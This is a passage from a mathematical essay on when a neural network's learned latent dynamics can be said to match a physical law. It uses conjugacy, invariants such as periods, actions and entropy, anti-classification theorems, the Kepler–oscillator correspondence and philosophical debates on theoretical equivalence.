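Banning time-dependent maps has no effect if the latent state contains a clock, because a map that depends on a state and the time is an ordinary map on a larger state that includes the time. Higgins and colleagues describe a network that could "cheat" by using three latent positions to hold the position, the velocity and the time, with the matching momenta set to zero. Its Hamiltonian is the momentum paired with the time, so Hamilton's equations advance the clock at rate 1 and leave the other two positions fixed. A powerful decoder can memorise the right picture for each clock reading, so the video looks perfect even though the latent rule contains no mechanics.

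With a and b for the starting position and momentum and c for the clock, the latent rule is

ȧ = 0,  ḃ = 0,  ċ = 1.

The decoder D(a, b, c) = (a cos c + b sin c, b cos c − a sin c) turns this latent rule into the oscillator, and D(a, b, c) = (a + bc, b) turns the same rule into the free particle. With either decoder, advancing the clock and then decoding gives the same state as decoding and then letting the physical system move for the same time. Each decoder is also smooth, does not depend on time and reaches every physical state, so it is a semiconjugacy from the latent rule onto the physical law. The decoder supplies the law here, although a semiconjugacy in this direction would normally mean that the latent rule contains the whole law.

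Higgins and colleagues note that a flexible enough fitted map would recover the true state perfectly from the cheating network, and they rely on the symplectic check to detect it. The check works because the network stores everything in latent positions. The symplectic condition depends on how the recovered position and momentum vary with both the latent positions and the latent momenta. If neither varies with any latent momentum, the fitted map cannot reproduce the pairing between position and momentum.

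A small change to the network would defeat the check. Let a be a latent position and b its momentum, and let the clock c have a separate momentum e, with Hamiltonian e. For any fixed clock reading, the oscillator decoder above is then a symplectic map of (a, b) and does not use e, so it meets the condition exactly. Canonical equivalence would also require the latent energy e to be a function of the decoded state, and it is not. An encoder that copied the true energy into e would hide this failure on recorded data. The investigator could detect it only by changing a or b and seeing that e stayed the same while the energy of the decoded motion changed.

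A more direct test is to let the latent state run for one full period and then encode the physical system again. The weight is back where it started, so an encoder that sees only the weight must return the original latent state, but the clock has advanced by 2π. The network is therefore not faithful in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense.

If a motion never returns to an earlier state, an encoder can pass even this test without breaking its rules. The amplitude of a damped swing shrinks over time, so the encoder can infer the elapsed time from the physical state. Kvalheim and Sontag's labels, a crossing point and a time relative to the crossing, give a damped oscillator smooth, invertible and time-independent coordinates for every state except rest. In these coordinates, the latent rule is again that time advances at a constant rate and the other coordinate stays fixed, whatever the friction.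 The frequency and decay rate can still distinguish two such oscillators under a smooth change of coordinates, but only if the comparison includes the resting state.

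## Invariants that must agree if two systems are the same

When a search for the map h between a latent rule and a physical law fails, either the two laws differ or the search was too weak. Comparing invariants can show that the laws differ without a search. An *invariant* of an equivalence is a quantity that has the same value in any two equivalent systems. For example, the periods of closed orbits are invariants of conjugacy. If even one invariant differs between the two systems, no h of the relevant kind exists, not even one too complicated for any fitting method to find.

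Equal invariants do not generally prove that two systems are the same. The doubling map and the logistic map 4x(1 − x) both have entropy ln 2, but they are not conjugate because the doubling map has one fixed point and the logistic map has two. An invariant is *complete* if equality also guarantees equivalence. Only complete invariants can show that two systems are the same without an explicit h.

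### What each notion preserves

| Quantity | Orbital equivalence | Topological conjugacy | Smooth conjugacy | Canonical equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvalues at a fixed point | No (the smooth version keeps their ratios) | No | Yes | Yes, and the signs of the modes' energies |
| Periods of closed orbits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topological entropy | No | Yes, if the state space is closed and bounded | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
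| Lyapunov exponents | No | No | Yes, if the derivatives of h and h⁻¹ stay bounded | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rotation number | Yes for flows on a torus, if h can be deformed into the identity | Yes for circle maps, if h keeps the direction round the circle | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Actions | No | No | No | Yes |

Topological entropy is the rate at which the number of distinguishable motions grows. It doubles if a system runs twice as fast, so orbital equivalence does not preserve it. A semiconjugacy maps a system onto one with equal or lower entropy, so a latent rule with less entropy than the physical law cannot contain the whole law.

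A *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate at which a small displacement grows along a trajectory. Suppose h is a smooth conjugacy with matrix of derivatives M. A small displacement a(t) in the first system corresponds to M a(t) in the second, with M evaluated at the first system's state at time t. If neither M nor its inverse ever stretches a vector by more than a factor C, the average growth rates up to time t differ by at most (2 ln C)/t, because M can change both the initial and the final length. This difference goes to zero as t increases, so corresponding trajectories have the same Lyapunov exponents.

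Without such a bound, even a smooth h can change the Lyapunov exponent. For example, the map h(x) = eˣ turns ẋ = 1 into ẏ = y on the positive numbers. Neighbouring values of x stay a constant distance apart, so the exponent is 0, while neighbouring values of y separate exponentially at rate 1, so the exponent is 1. Comparing the Lyapunov exponents of a reservoir computer (a type of recurrent network) with those of its target therefore requires the bound to hold.

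### The pendulum's period

A pendulum that swings out to an angle a has energy −cos a, so its speed at angle q is √(2 cos q − 2 cos a). Its period is four times the time from the bottom to the turning point:

T = 4 ∫₀ᵃ dq / √(2 cos q − 2 cos a).

Gauss found a quick way to evaluate this integral. Start with the numbers 1 and cos(a/2), and repeatedly replace the pair by its average and the square root of its product. The two numbers soon agree, and T is 2π divided by their common value. For a = 90° the pairs are

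(1, 0.7071), (0.8536, 0.8409), (0.8472, 0.8472),

so T = 2π/0.8472 = 7.416. This is 1.180 times 2π, the period of very small swings.

Suppose every closed orbit of a latent system has the same period, as in a linear oscillator. The pendulum has swings with periods near 6.28 and a swing with period 7.416, so we can rule out a conjugacy between the two systems without knowing anything about h. Adding latent dimensions does not make a linear system conjugate to the pendulum, because the closed orbits of a finite-dimensional linear system have only finitely many different periods, while the pendulum's periods fill a continuous range.

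The size of the mismatch also matters, since no trained network has exactly the right periods. Over ten swings at 90°, a model with the small-swing period gets 1.8 cycles ahead of the pendulum. At 10° the pendulum's period exceeds the small-swing value of 2π by only 0.19%, so the model gets 0.02 cycles ahead over ten swings. If the recordings contain only narrow swings, a constant period in the latent system is weak evidence that the network learned the wrong law.

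Most latent rules advance in steps of a fixed length Δt and rarely return exactly to an earlier state, so the *rotation number* can replace the period. It is the average fraction of a full turn completed per step, which equals Δt/T for a pendulum swing. With Δt = 0.1, it is 0.0159 for small swings and 0.0135 at 90°. An investigator can measure it by running the latent rule for many steps and counting turns about the resting state.

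### The same periods with different actions

Periods distinguish fewer systems than they seem to, because a conjugacy can map an orbit to one with a different amplitude. If two families of closed orbits each surround a resting state, and their periods rise steadily with amplitude over the same range of values, then each orbit in one family has exactly one partner with the same period in the other. We can then draw a line outwards from each resting state across all its orbits, and match states on partner orbits that are the same time past the line. This map commutes with the motion. It is also smooth if the lines are smooth and suitably chosen and the period changes at a nonzero rate with energy, including at the resting state.

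To find out whether a period rises steadily, one can use a test due to Chicone, which Nascimento (2025), in *Monotonicity of the period function for planar Hamiltonian vector fields*, extends to a wider class of systems. For a particle of mass 1 with potential energy F, measured from the resting state, compute

N = 6F(F″)² − 3(F′)²F″ − 2FF′F‴.

If N is never negative over the range of the swings, the period never falls as the energy rises. For the pendulum, F = 1 − cos x and N = (1 − cos x)²(2 − cos x). N is positive everywhere except at the resting state, so the period keeps rising with energy, from 2π to infinity.

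The law q̈ = −q + q² describes a very different system, a particle in a lopsided well. The potential rises without limit on the left, but on the right the particle can escape over a lip at q = 1. Here F = x²/2 − x³/3 and N = x⁴(5 − 2x)/3, which is also positive throughout the well except at rest. The period again rises from 2π to infinity. The pendulum's swings are therefore smoothly conjugate to the particle's swings in the well. The pendulum's 90° swing corresponds to the particle moving between about q = −0.43 and q = 0.65.

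A canonical map cannot rearrange the orbits in this way, because it preserves the area each one encloses, which is 2π times the action I. Canonical equivalence therefore requires the same period at each value of I. But for small swings, the pendulum's frequency is about 1 − I/8, while the particle's is about 1 − 5I/6. A change of units cannot make the two systems match, because no single factor works for all orbits. Matching the frequencies near rest requires multiplying the particle's actions by 6.7, while matching the areas enclosed by the borderline trajectories, 16 for the pendulum and 1.2 for the particle, requires a factor of 13.3.

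A smooth conjugacy between a latent rule and the pendulum's swings shows that the network has the right range of periods, but it does not distinguish the pendulum from the lopsided well. Comparing actions distinguishes them, provided the network supplies its own pairing of positions with momenta, because without that pairing areas in its latent space have no physical meaning. Extending the comparison to energies above those of the swings also separates the two laws, since the pendulum then rotates in full circles while the particle escapes the well.

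### Energy as a function of action

For a family of closed orbits in a system with one position and one momentum, the energy as a function of action, K(I), is a complete invariant of canonical equivalence. The frequency is dK/dI, so

T = 2π dI/dK.

The period at every action thus determines K up to an additive constant. If two families cover the same range of actions and have the same K, mapping each point to the point with the same action and angle is a canonical equivalence between them.

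Whether the match extends to the resting state depends on the shape of the energy's minimum there. Martynchuk and Vũ Ngọc (2023), in *On the symplectic geometry of Aₖ singularities*, note that the action is still enough if the minimum is an ordinary quadratic one, as the pendulum's is, but not if it is flatter, as it is for p² + q⁴. In the flatter case, two systems can have the same energies and enclosed areas although no smooth canonical map near the resting state connects them. For systems with more degrees of freedom, *Symplectic classification for universal unfoldings of Aₙ singularities in integrable systems* (2025) describes the action variables as complete in many cases but not all.

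Nascimento (2024), in *Analytic conjugation between planar differential systems and potential systems*, cites a theorem that two Hamiltonian systems with quadratic minima are analytically conjugate exactly when they have the same period function. The paper expresses the period as a function of energy, so this condition is right for conjugacy by an area-preserving map but too strict if the map need not preserve area. For example, the pendulum and the lopsided well are analytically conjugate near rest, but their periods at small energies E are about 2π(1 + E/8) and 2π(1 + 5E/6).

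Even a complete invariant does not determine the formula for the force. Nascimento shows how to build a symmetric potential with any period function that an analytic system of this kind can have. This construction, applied to the lopsided well, gives a symmetric well with the same K(I) near the bottom. A canonical map connects the two, although their forces have different formulas.

Near a borderline trajectory, such as the one between the pendulum's swings and its rotations, the relevant invariant has a different form. When the pendulum's energy is a small amount h below the borderline, its period is about 2 ln(32/h). In *Semi-global symplectic invariants of the Euler top*, Papadopoulos and Dullin (2013) use a complete invariant built from the action near such a trajectory. They count two systems as equivalent if a canonical map takes curves of constant energy in one to curves of constant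 energy in the other, even if the energies are relabelled. After they remove the symmetries that would make the borderline trajectories look different, the first coefficient of the pendulum's invariant is ln 32.

Papadopoulos and Dullin compare the pendulum with the *Euler top*, a rigid body spinning freely in space. The top's coefficient depends on how its mass is distributed but never exceeds ln 4. The pendulum's coefficient is larger, so no Euler top matches it. This comparison requires fixed units of area, because multiplying all areas by 8 adds ln 8 to the coefficient and turns ln 4 into ln 32. A test that allowed such a change would also have to compare later terms. Papadopoulos and Dullin also mention an older theorem that reduces the motion of a rigid body to that of a pendulum. It doesn't contradict their result, because it changes the body's Poisson tensor.

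### Rotation numbers and entropy

The earliest of these complete invariants is the rotation number, which Poincaré found in the nineteenth century. As Peng (2025) recounts in *An anti-classification theorem for minimal homeomorphisms on the torus*, Poincaré showed that a continuous, invertible map of the circle with a dense orbit (one that comes arbitrarily close to every point) is topologically conjugate to the rotation with the same rotation number. Denjoy proved that any invertible circle map with two continuous derivatives has a dense orbit if its rotation number is irrational. If the rotation number is rational, the map has periodic points, and conjugacy also depends on their number, stability and order around the circle.

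Entropy is a complete invariant for Bernoulli shifts. A state of a Bernoulli shift is an infinite sequence of independent throws of a die, possibly loaded, and the map shifts the sequence by one throw. Its entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of face i. Ornstein proved in 1970 that two Bernoulli shifts with the same entropy are isomorphic, meaning that an invertible map between them preserves all probabilities and commutes with the shifts. This map need not be continuous, and it may leave out a set of states with total probability zero.

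A fair four-sided die and a five-sided die with face probabilities ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛ both have entropy ln 4. Their shifts are therefore isomorphic in Ornstein's sense, but they are not topologically conjugate because they have different numbers of fixed points. A fixed point is a record in which every throw is the same, so the first shift has four and the second has five.

Equal entropy guarantees that two Bernoulli shifts are isomorphic, but it does not guarantee this for other systems. Foreman and Gorodetski (2022) report in *Anti-classification results for smooth dynamical systems* that Ornstein and Shields constructed uncountably many non-isomorphic systems with any given entropy, all from a slightly wider class of random-looking systems. Feldman then proved that no numerical invariant could classify that class. Koopman spectra are also incomplete invariants in general, although they classify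 some simpler systems.

Simple invariants are more often complete when h is less restricted. *Open questions in descriptive set theory and dynamical systems* (Buzzi, Chandgotia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for smooth surface maps that mix the whole surface and have positive entropy. If h may be discontinuous, the entropy and the number of periodic points of each period are together complete for these maps. Allowing discontinuity makes the invariants easier to use, but two systems with matching invariants are then shown to be the same only in a weak sense.

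### Anti-classification theorems

In 1962 Stephen Smale proposed classifying the smooth invertible maps of a given *manifold* up to topological conjugacy by "numerical and algebraic invariants". A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up, such as a circle, a sphere or the pendulum's cylinder. Smale rejected smooth conjugacy as too fine, partly because it distinguishes maps by their eigenvalues at a fixed point.

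Foreman and Gorodetski proved that classifying systems by numerical invariants cannot succeed in general. In two or more dimensions, no Borel numerical invariant completely classifies smooth maps up to topological conjugacy. In five or more dimensions, the conjugacy relation itself is not Borel.

A Borel procedure starts from questions one can answer from a good enough approximation of a map, such as whether the map moves a certain point by more than 0.1. It may combine countably many answers with "and", "or" and "not", and then combine the results in the same way. Limits, infinite sums and counts of periodic points all fit this description. Foreman and Gorodetski argue that Borel procedures include anything one could reasonably call a construction with countably many steps. Every computer program that always finishes falls well within this class.

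"No complete numerical invariant" then means that no Borel rule assigns a number to each map so that two maps get the same number exactly when they are conjugate. Allowing an infinite list of numbers makes no difference, because the digits of one real number can encode the whole list. "Not Borel" is stronger. It means that no single Borel procedure can decide, for every pair of maps, whether they are conjugate, even when both maps are given to unlimited precision. Two maps are conjugate if at least one h works, out of uncountably many candidates, and no countable series of tests can determine this for all pairs.

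The proof in two dimensions encodes an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in a map. Ever smaller discs close in on each of two points, a and b. The map rotates the nth disc near a and the nth disc near b with different periods, and these two rotations are swapped if the nth digit is 1. Further discs with their own periods act as markers that force any conjugacy to keep a and b where they are.

Two of these maps are conjugate exactly when their sequences agree from some digit onwards. A conjugacy h must send each disc to one with the same period. If the sequences differ in only finitely many digits, h can exchange finitely many pairs of discs and remain continuous. If they differ in infinitely many, h must fix a but send discs arbitrarily close to a to places near b, so it cannot be continuous.

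A coin-tossing argument shows that no number can capture this relation. Suppose a Borel rule gave two sequences the same number exactly when they agree from some digit onwards, and choose the digits by tossing a coin. Changing finitely many tosses never changes the number, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability that the number lies below any given threshold is 0 or 1. One particular number therefore comes up with probability 1. But only countably many sequences eventually agree with a given one, and together they have probability 0. The rule must therefore give the same number to some sequences that do not eventually agree, which contradicts the assumption.

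Peng reports that Foreman and Gorodetski, and independently Vejnar, have since proved that the relation is not Borel on manifolds of any dimension. *Anti-classification results for conjugacy of diffeomorphisms on manifolds* (Peng, 2025) shows that in two or more dimensions even *countable structures* cannot classify smooth maps up to topological conjugacy. Countable structures, such as networks of countably many points and links, make precise what Smale meant by algebraic invariants. In his paper on the torus, Peng proves the same for torus maps in which every orbit is dense, using maps that are continuous but not smooth. On the circle, Poincaré's rotation number classifies maps with dense orbits completely.

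The two kinds of impossibility do not always occur together. *The conjugacy and flip conjugacy problem for Cantor minimal systems* (Deka, García-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) covers maps whose every orbit is dense in the Cantor set, a dust-like set of points. Conjugacy between these maps is not Borel, yet countable structures classify them, and the difficulty lies in deciding whether two of those structures are the same.

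*Anti-classification for flows on two-tori* (Goncharuk, 2025) extends the theorems to flows. The torus is a natural state space in mechanics because two uncoupled oscillators with fixed amplitudes move on one. The construction starts with a flow that winds round the torus at an irrational slope φ and adds two small islands, each of which stops one incoming trajectory. Let ρ be the shift of one island relative to the other. Two such flows are orbitally equivalent exactly when their values of ρ differ by an integer multiple of φ, ignoring full turns. The values equivalent to any given ρ are dense in the circle, so no complete Borel numerical invariant exists. This holds even among real-analytic flows, which are given locally by convergent power series.

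Related theorems cover area-preserving maps of surfaces, which are symplectic. *Measure Preserving Diffeomorphisms of the Torus are Unclassifiable* (2017) covers isomorphism in Ornstein's sense, and *Anti-classification results for the Kakutani equivalence relation* (Gerber and Kunde, 2021) covers a looser relation that allows changes of timing. So preserving area does not make the general problem easy, although neither result is about canonical equivalence.

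### What the theorems rule out in practice

The anti-classification theorems concern whole classes of systems. For two given systems, a mathematician may still find an explicit conjugacy h, as for the logistic and tent maps, or an invariant that differs between them, as for the pendulum and the linear oscillator. But there is no fixed set of measurements whose agreement would prove conjugacy for any learned rule and any physical law. Showing that a network's rule is conjugate to the true one therefore requires either an explicit h or a restricted class of systems with a known complete invariant.

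Many useful classes of systems have a complete invariant. For a uniformly hyperbolic smooth map of a torus, an integer matrix determines the conjugacy class, up to an integer change of basis. Structurally stable maps of a given compact manifold fall into countably many conjugacy classes, so an integer can label each class, though this argument does not show how to compute the label. Flows in the plane have a combinatorial invariant for orbital equivalence, a diagram of how their special trajectories connect. For the swings of a pendulum, K(I) determines whether two systems are canonically equivalent.

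It is less clear whether ordinary neural networks avoid the hard cases. Foreman and Gorodetski's maps, with infinitely many discs closing in on a point, look nothing like a trained network. A network built from functions such as tanh computes a real-analytic map, and Buzzi and colleagues list the classification of real-analytic invertible maps as an open problem, along with that of typical smooth maps. However, Goncharuk shows that hard-to-classify flows on the torus occur in typical families with only seven adjustable parameters. Having finitely many parameters therefore does not guarantee that a class of networks is easy to classify.

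An encoder can remove much of the difficulty of testing conjugacy. Deka and colleagues cite a theorem by Kaya about maps of the Cantor set in which every orbit is dense. If each map comes with one marked state, and h must send one marked state to the other, conjugacy becomes Borel. Once h(p) is known for one state p, the equation h(fⁿ(p)) = gⁿ(h(p)) determines h along the whole orbit, and continuity determines it everywhere else. An encoder supplies pairs (p, h(p)) by assigning a latent state to each observed physical state. The investigator can then test that h instead of asking whether any h exists.

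## Whether the same motion means the same law

Finding a map h that carries one motion to another does not prove that the two systems obey the same physical law. The map compares only the motions of two isolated systems, whereas a law such as gravitation applies to planets at any distance from suns of any mass and also determines how a planet would respond to a push. Motions under gravity and under the force of a spring, for example, can agree closely even though the laws differ.

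### A planet as an oscillator

Write a planet's position in its orbital plane as a complex number z, with the Sun at 0 and r = |z|. Newton's law of gravitation gives

z̈ = −μz/r³,

where μ measures the strength of the Sun's pull. The energy per unit of mass, E = |ż|²/2 − μ/r, is negative for closed orbits.

Now set z = w² and measure time on a new clock s, with dt = r ds. Squaring a complex number squares its distance from 0 and doubles its angle, so r = |w|². A prime marks rates of change on the new clock, and w̄ is the complex conjugate of w. The velocity becomes ż = 2w′/w̄, and the energy becomes

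E = (2|w′|² − μ)/|w|².

Differentiating the velocity and substituting it into Newton's law gives 2w″w̄ = 2|w′|² − μ. The right-hand side equals E|w|², which is Eww̄, so we can cancel w̄. For negative E the result is

w″ + (|E|/2)w = 0.

This is the law of a weight on a spring, free to move in two dimensions, with spring constant |E|/2. The weight traces an ellipse centred on 0, and squaring turns it into an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

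With μ = 1, a circular orbit of radius 1 has E = −½. The oscillator then has angular frequency ½ and takes 2π units of s to complete half a cycle, from w to −w. Since w and −w have the same square, the planet completes a whole orbit in that time. For an orbit four times as large, E is −⅛ and half a cycle takes 4π units of s. Each unit of s now corresponds to four units of ordinary time on average, so the planet's year is 16π, eight times the smaller orbit's year of 2π, as Kepler's third law requires.

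The map from oscillator states to planet states meets none of the earlier definitions of sameness. It changes the timing, which rules out conjugacy and semiconjugacy, and it is two-to-one, which rules out orbital equivalence. If we count w and −w as one state and leave out collisions with the Sun, the map becomes a smooth orbital equivalence on each energy level. We can also use a single oscillator, w″ + w = 0, for all the closed orbits if we divide the ordinary time that passes per unit of new time by √(|E|/2). The dependence on energy then appears in the definition of the new time and in how the map converts velocities.

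On a single energy level, we can also correct the timing. Every orbit with E = −½ takes 2π, as does every half-cycle of the matching oscillator. On an elongated orbit, the planet runs ahead of a steady clock after its closest approach to the Sun and falls behind after its farthest point, but this lead returns to zero after each orbit. Shifting each state along its orbit by the planet's current lead makes the map an exact smooth conjugacy, provided we still count w and −w as one state and leave out collisions. A recording of orbits at one energy could therefore pass a strict test of conjugacy with a spring.

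### What the oscillator lacks

If a network's latent rule were the single oscillator w″ + w = 0, and its decoder squared w to draw the planet, it would draw the shape of every closed orbit correctly. But it would give a planet close to the Sun the same orbital period as a distant one, and it would get the speed wrong along any orbit that is not a circle. It also could not produce the motion of comets that escape the Sun, because they have positive energy, for which the equation becomes w″ = (E/2)w and the solutions grow exponentially.

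The network could make up for some of this by storing E and computing the date from t′ = |w|². It could then forecast the motion of any single undisturbed planet. The encoder would still be a problem, because it has to choose between w and −w, while the latent rule turns one into the other with every orbit. Like the network with a clock in its latent state, this one is therefore not faithful in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense, even though its pictures could be perfect.

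A push on the planet exposes a larger difference. If a rocket engine adds a constant acceleration F, the same calculation gives

w″ = (E/2)w + |w|²w̄F/2.

The steady push has become a force that grows with the cube of the distance from the centre. E changes for as long as the engine runs, so the "spring constant" changes too. Someone who knew only the law of springs would not predict this response.

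### Rigid bodies and ellipsoids

The *Maupertuis principle*, from the eighteenth century, applies to a particle moving on a curved surface with potential energy V. At a fixed energy E greater than V everywhere, the particle follows the same tracks, though generally with different timing, as a force-free particle on a surface where all squared lengths are multiplied by E − V. These force-free tracks are *geodesics*, the straightest possible paths. Bolsinov, Kozlov and Fomenko (1995), in *The Maupertuis principle and geodesic flows on the sphere*, state the result as a smooth orbital equivalence on one energy level. A different energy requires a different geometry. A network trained on tracks at one energy could therefore reproduce them using a law that contains no force.

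They also report a less obvious match, which Bolsinov and Fomenko proved in 1994, between a rigid body and a particle. The body spins freely about its centre of mass, with angular momentum perpendicular to a chosen direction in space. The particle slides on an ellipsoid with three unequal axes, without friction or outside forces. For every such body with three unequal moments of inertia, there is an ellipsoid, unique up to size, for which the two motions are topologically orbitally equivalent. The converse also holds if one allows moments of inertia that no real body could have.

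The proof compares invariants of the two systems. Each system has two stable closed trajectories, which are rotations about the axes of greatest and least inertia for the body, and cross-sections perpendicular to the longest and shortest axes for the ellipsoid. Nearby trajectories wind around each of these at a definite rate per circuit. In this case the two winding rates determine the system up to orbital equivalence, and the two ratios between the ellipsoid's axes can be adjusted to match the body's rates.

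Conjugacy also requires the periods to agree. There are three to compare, because each system also has an unstable closed trajectory, which for the body is rotation about its middle axis. Together with the winding rates, this gives five numbers to match, but an ellipsoid has only three adjustable lengths. Orel (1997), in *The Euler problem in solid body dynamics and the Jacobi problem*, proved that no continuous change of coordinates turns one system into the other, except in the trivial case where the ellipsoid is a sphere and the body has three equal moments of inertia.

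The orbital equivalence is not smooth either. A smooth one would have to preserve the factor by which a small deviation from the unstable trajectory grows in each circuit. Bolsinov and Dullin computed this factor for both systems and found no body and ellipsoid that matched in both the factor and the winding rates. Bolsinov and colleagues treat the computation as a numerical experiment that could have missed a match far from the computed range. Bolsinov and Dullin (1997), in *On Euler Case in Rigid Body Dynamics and Jacobi Problem*, state without this caveat that the equivalence cannot be made smooth. So a network that ran the ellipsoid's law could reproduce the pattern of the body's tumbling, including which rotations are stable, and still get the rates wrong.

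A match between tracks can still carry information. In *Geodesic equivalence and integrability*, Topalov and Matveev study pairs of geometries on the same surface that have the same geodesics, ignoring speed. They show that if the two geometries differ by more than a constant factor, the pair yields additional conserved quantities. The ellipsoid's geometry has such a partner, so tracks recorded without times could not show which of the two geometries a particle obeys. No such pair exists on a closed surface with two or more holes, such as a pretzel's, so there the tracks determine the geometry up to a constant factor.

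### Equivalent theories in philosophy

Philosophers of physics similarly ask when two whole theories differ only in how they describe the world. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) surveys the answers. Most philosophers agree that equivalent theories must make the same predictions. Some, mainly before the 1970s, held that making the same predictions is also enough, often because they thought that only testable claims have meaning. If they were right, two networks that agreed on every possible observation would contain the same law, even if they worked differently inside. John Norton reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If no possible observation could distinguish two theories, Norton argued, they would have to be so closely related that either they were the same theory or one of them contained something superfluous.

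Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed a stricter standard in the 1970s, under which each theory must be translatable into the other so that true claims stay true. This is close to requiring a conjugacy, and like conjugacy it can wrongly count theories about different things as equivalent. The mathematics of Brownian motion describes both a pollen grain jostled by water and the price of a stock, so replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory perfectly into the other. Some philosophers, including Kevin Coffey, argue that no formal criterion can settle whether two theories are equivalent, because that depends on what people take the theories to describe.

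Philosophers also disagree about whether theories are equivalent when the translation between them merges several descriptions into one. Newtonian gravity has a version with no gravitational force, in which bodies follow geodesics of a curved spacetime. Several gravitational fields correspond to the same curved spacetime, so the translation back is not unique, and Glymour concluded that the theories are inequivalent. Weatherall answers that this depends on whether one already regards those fields as descriptions of the same situation. The same question arises for the states w and −w. If no measurement can tell them apart, they are two names for one state of the planet, and the two-to-one map is no obstacle to equivalence.

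Classical mechanics has a similar dispute over whether its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are equivalent. Lagrangian mechanics describes a state by positions and velocities, Hamiltonian mechanics by positions and momenta, and textbooks usually treat the two as equivalent. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are not, because Hamiltonian mechanics has less mathematical structure. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, replies that requiring identical structure is too strict, since it would also separate two versions of general relativity that differ only in a sign convention. Barrett prefers *categorical equivalence*, which requires a way to translate the systems one theory can describe into those of the other and back, preserving both the predictions and the relations among those systems. Whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics meet this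 standard depends on which relations one counts as part of each theory.

Barrett's positive result covers systems in which velocities and momenta determine each other. Bradley (2025) argues that this result can be extended to gauge theories, which lack this property and have many mathematical descriptions of the same physical situation.

The argument that equivalent dynamics means the same law is strongest for a system that nobody will ever disturb, alter or connect to another. If the two descriptions also give the same instrument readings, no further observation of that system could distinguish them. Physicists rely on this whenever they change coordinates to solve a problem. But a law also determines what would happen in other circumstances, and a match on one isolated system doesn't show that the two descriptions would agree there.

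### Measurements and pushes

The pollen grain and the stock price suggest adding a first requirement to conjugacy, that h must match each measured quantity with the same kind of quantity. Take the linear oscillator with frequency 1 and let h be a quarter-turn of its phase space, (q, p) → (p, −q). This map is canonical, keeps the energy and commutes with the motion, so by these tests it is an equivalence between the oscillator and itself. Yet it pairs a weight at rest at distance 1 from the middle with a weight passing through the middle at speed 1.

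If m(x) is the instrument's reading in the physical state x, and D is the network's decoder, the added requirement is

D(h(x)) = m(x).

The requirement that D∘h = m excludes the quarter-turn if m and D both return position. The decoder D has to be the network's own, because an investigator who fitted a new one could always choose D = m∘h⁻¹, which satisfies the requirement for any invertible h.

Pushing a system can reveal information that watching it in isolation does not. In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, Curiel (2011) starts from the observation that outside forces directly change velocities but never positions. A free particle obeys ẋ = v and v̇ = 0. Under a force F, in units where the mass is 1, only the second equation changes, to v̇ = F. The laws under two different forces therefore differ only in the equation for v̇. The whole set of possible forces thus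 determines which quantities are positions, and Curiel thinks Hamiltonian mechanics has no principled way to define this.

One can use this test without accepting Curiel's view of Hamiltonian mechanics. The first section disguised an oscillator by setting u = q + p and v = p. With an outside force F, its equations become

u̇ = −u + 2v + F,  v̇ = −u + v + F.

The force enters both equations, so neither u nor v is a position. Their difference, u − v, is the original q, and the force cancels from its rate of change. An investigator who could push the weight and watch the latent state would find the position this way without being told the coordinates. To count as a translation of the law, h must map the motion under each force to the latent motion under the same force. Investigators can check this in networks that take actions as inputs.

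### One spring constant and many

Two models that match at one setting may differ at others. A weight of mass 1 on a spring with constant k obeys q̈ = −kq. We can compare this law with three models that a network might have learned from recordings made at k = 1.

| Law | At k = 1 | At k = 4 | Angular frequency at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True law, q̈ = −kq | q̈ = −q | q̈ = −4q | 2 |
| Ignores k, q̈ = −q | q̈ = −q | q̈ = −q | 1 |
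| Squares k, q̈ = −k²q | q̈ = −q | q̈ = −16q | 4 |
| Adds a term, q̈ = −kq − (k − 1)q³ | q̈ = −q | q̈ = −4q − 3q³ | 2 for small swings, higher for wide ones |

At k = 1 all three models are identical to the true law, so they are equivalent to it under every definition. At k = 4 none of them is conjugate to the true law, because their periods differ from the true period. The model that ignores k would still pass a looser test that allowed a new unit of time for each spring, even though it has learned nothing about stiffness. All three models pass the test of orbital equivalence, which is also looser, because every swing is still a closed loop around the resting state.

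The model that squares k is a more debatable failure. With an input of 2, it behaves exactly like a real spring with k = 4, so it produces the right family of motions but numbers them wrongly. If k is only a label the experimenters gave their springs, renumbering seems fair. If they measured k from how far a known weight stretched each spring, k has a physical meaning and the model is wrong. No renumbering or change of time unit can correct the model with the cubic term, because its period depends on the amplitude.

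A fair test of a family therefore fixes in advance how the parameters correspond and requires a match at every value. It should let h vary with k, because a correct network might use action and angle, whose definitions in terms of q and p depend on k. But the more freely h can vary, the more the test must rely on measurements and pushes to constrain it.

Parameters and external forces have to be tested together when mass can vary. With mass m the law is q̈ = −(k/m)q, so the free motion depends only on the ratio k/m. A network could learn this ratio and forecast every free oscillation correctly without representing mass and stiffness separately. Weights with k = m = 1 and k = m = 2, for example, have the same free motion. A steady force of 1 distinguishes them because it moves the resting point by 1/k, which is 1 for the first weight and ½ for the second.

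The planet and the oscillator match badly as families. In the oscillator's variables, the definition of E rearranges to

|w′|²/2 + |E||w|²/4 = μ/4.

The left-hand side is the oscillator's energy. The strength of the Sun's pull, which is part of the planet's law, has become the energy of the oscillator's state, and the planet's energy has become the spring constant. Making the Sun heavier while keeping E fixed therefore makes the oscillator swing wider under the same law, while giving the planet more energy changes the oscillator's law. Because the correspondence exchanges what the law fixes with what the starting state sets, it does not translate one family of laws into the other.

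### Boundaries and combined systems

Wolf and Read (2023), in *Respecting Boundaries*, argue that equations of motion do not contain everything testable about a theory. Their main example is electromagnetism, which physicists can formulate with electric and magnetic fields or with potentials from which the fields follow. Weatherall had argued that the two formulations are equivalent, assuming that the fields contain all the observable content. Wolf and Read object that this leaves out what happens at the boundary between a subsystem and its surroundings. They accept that the formulations are equivalent but doubt that agreement on the dynamics establishes it. They think an account that includes boundary conditions might.

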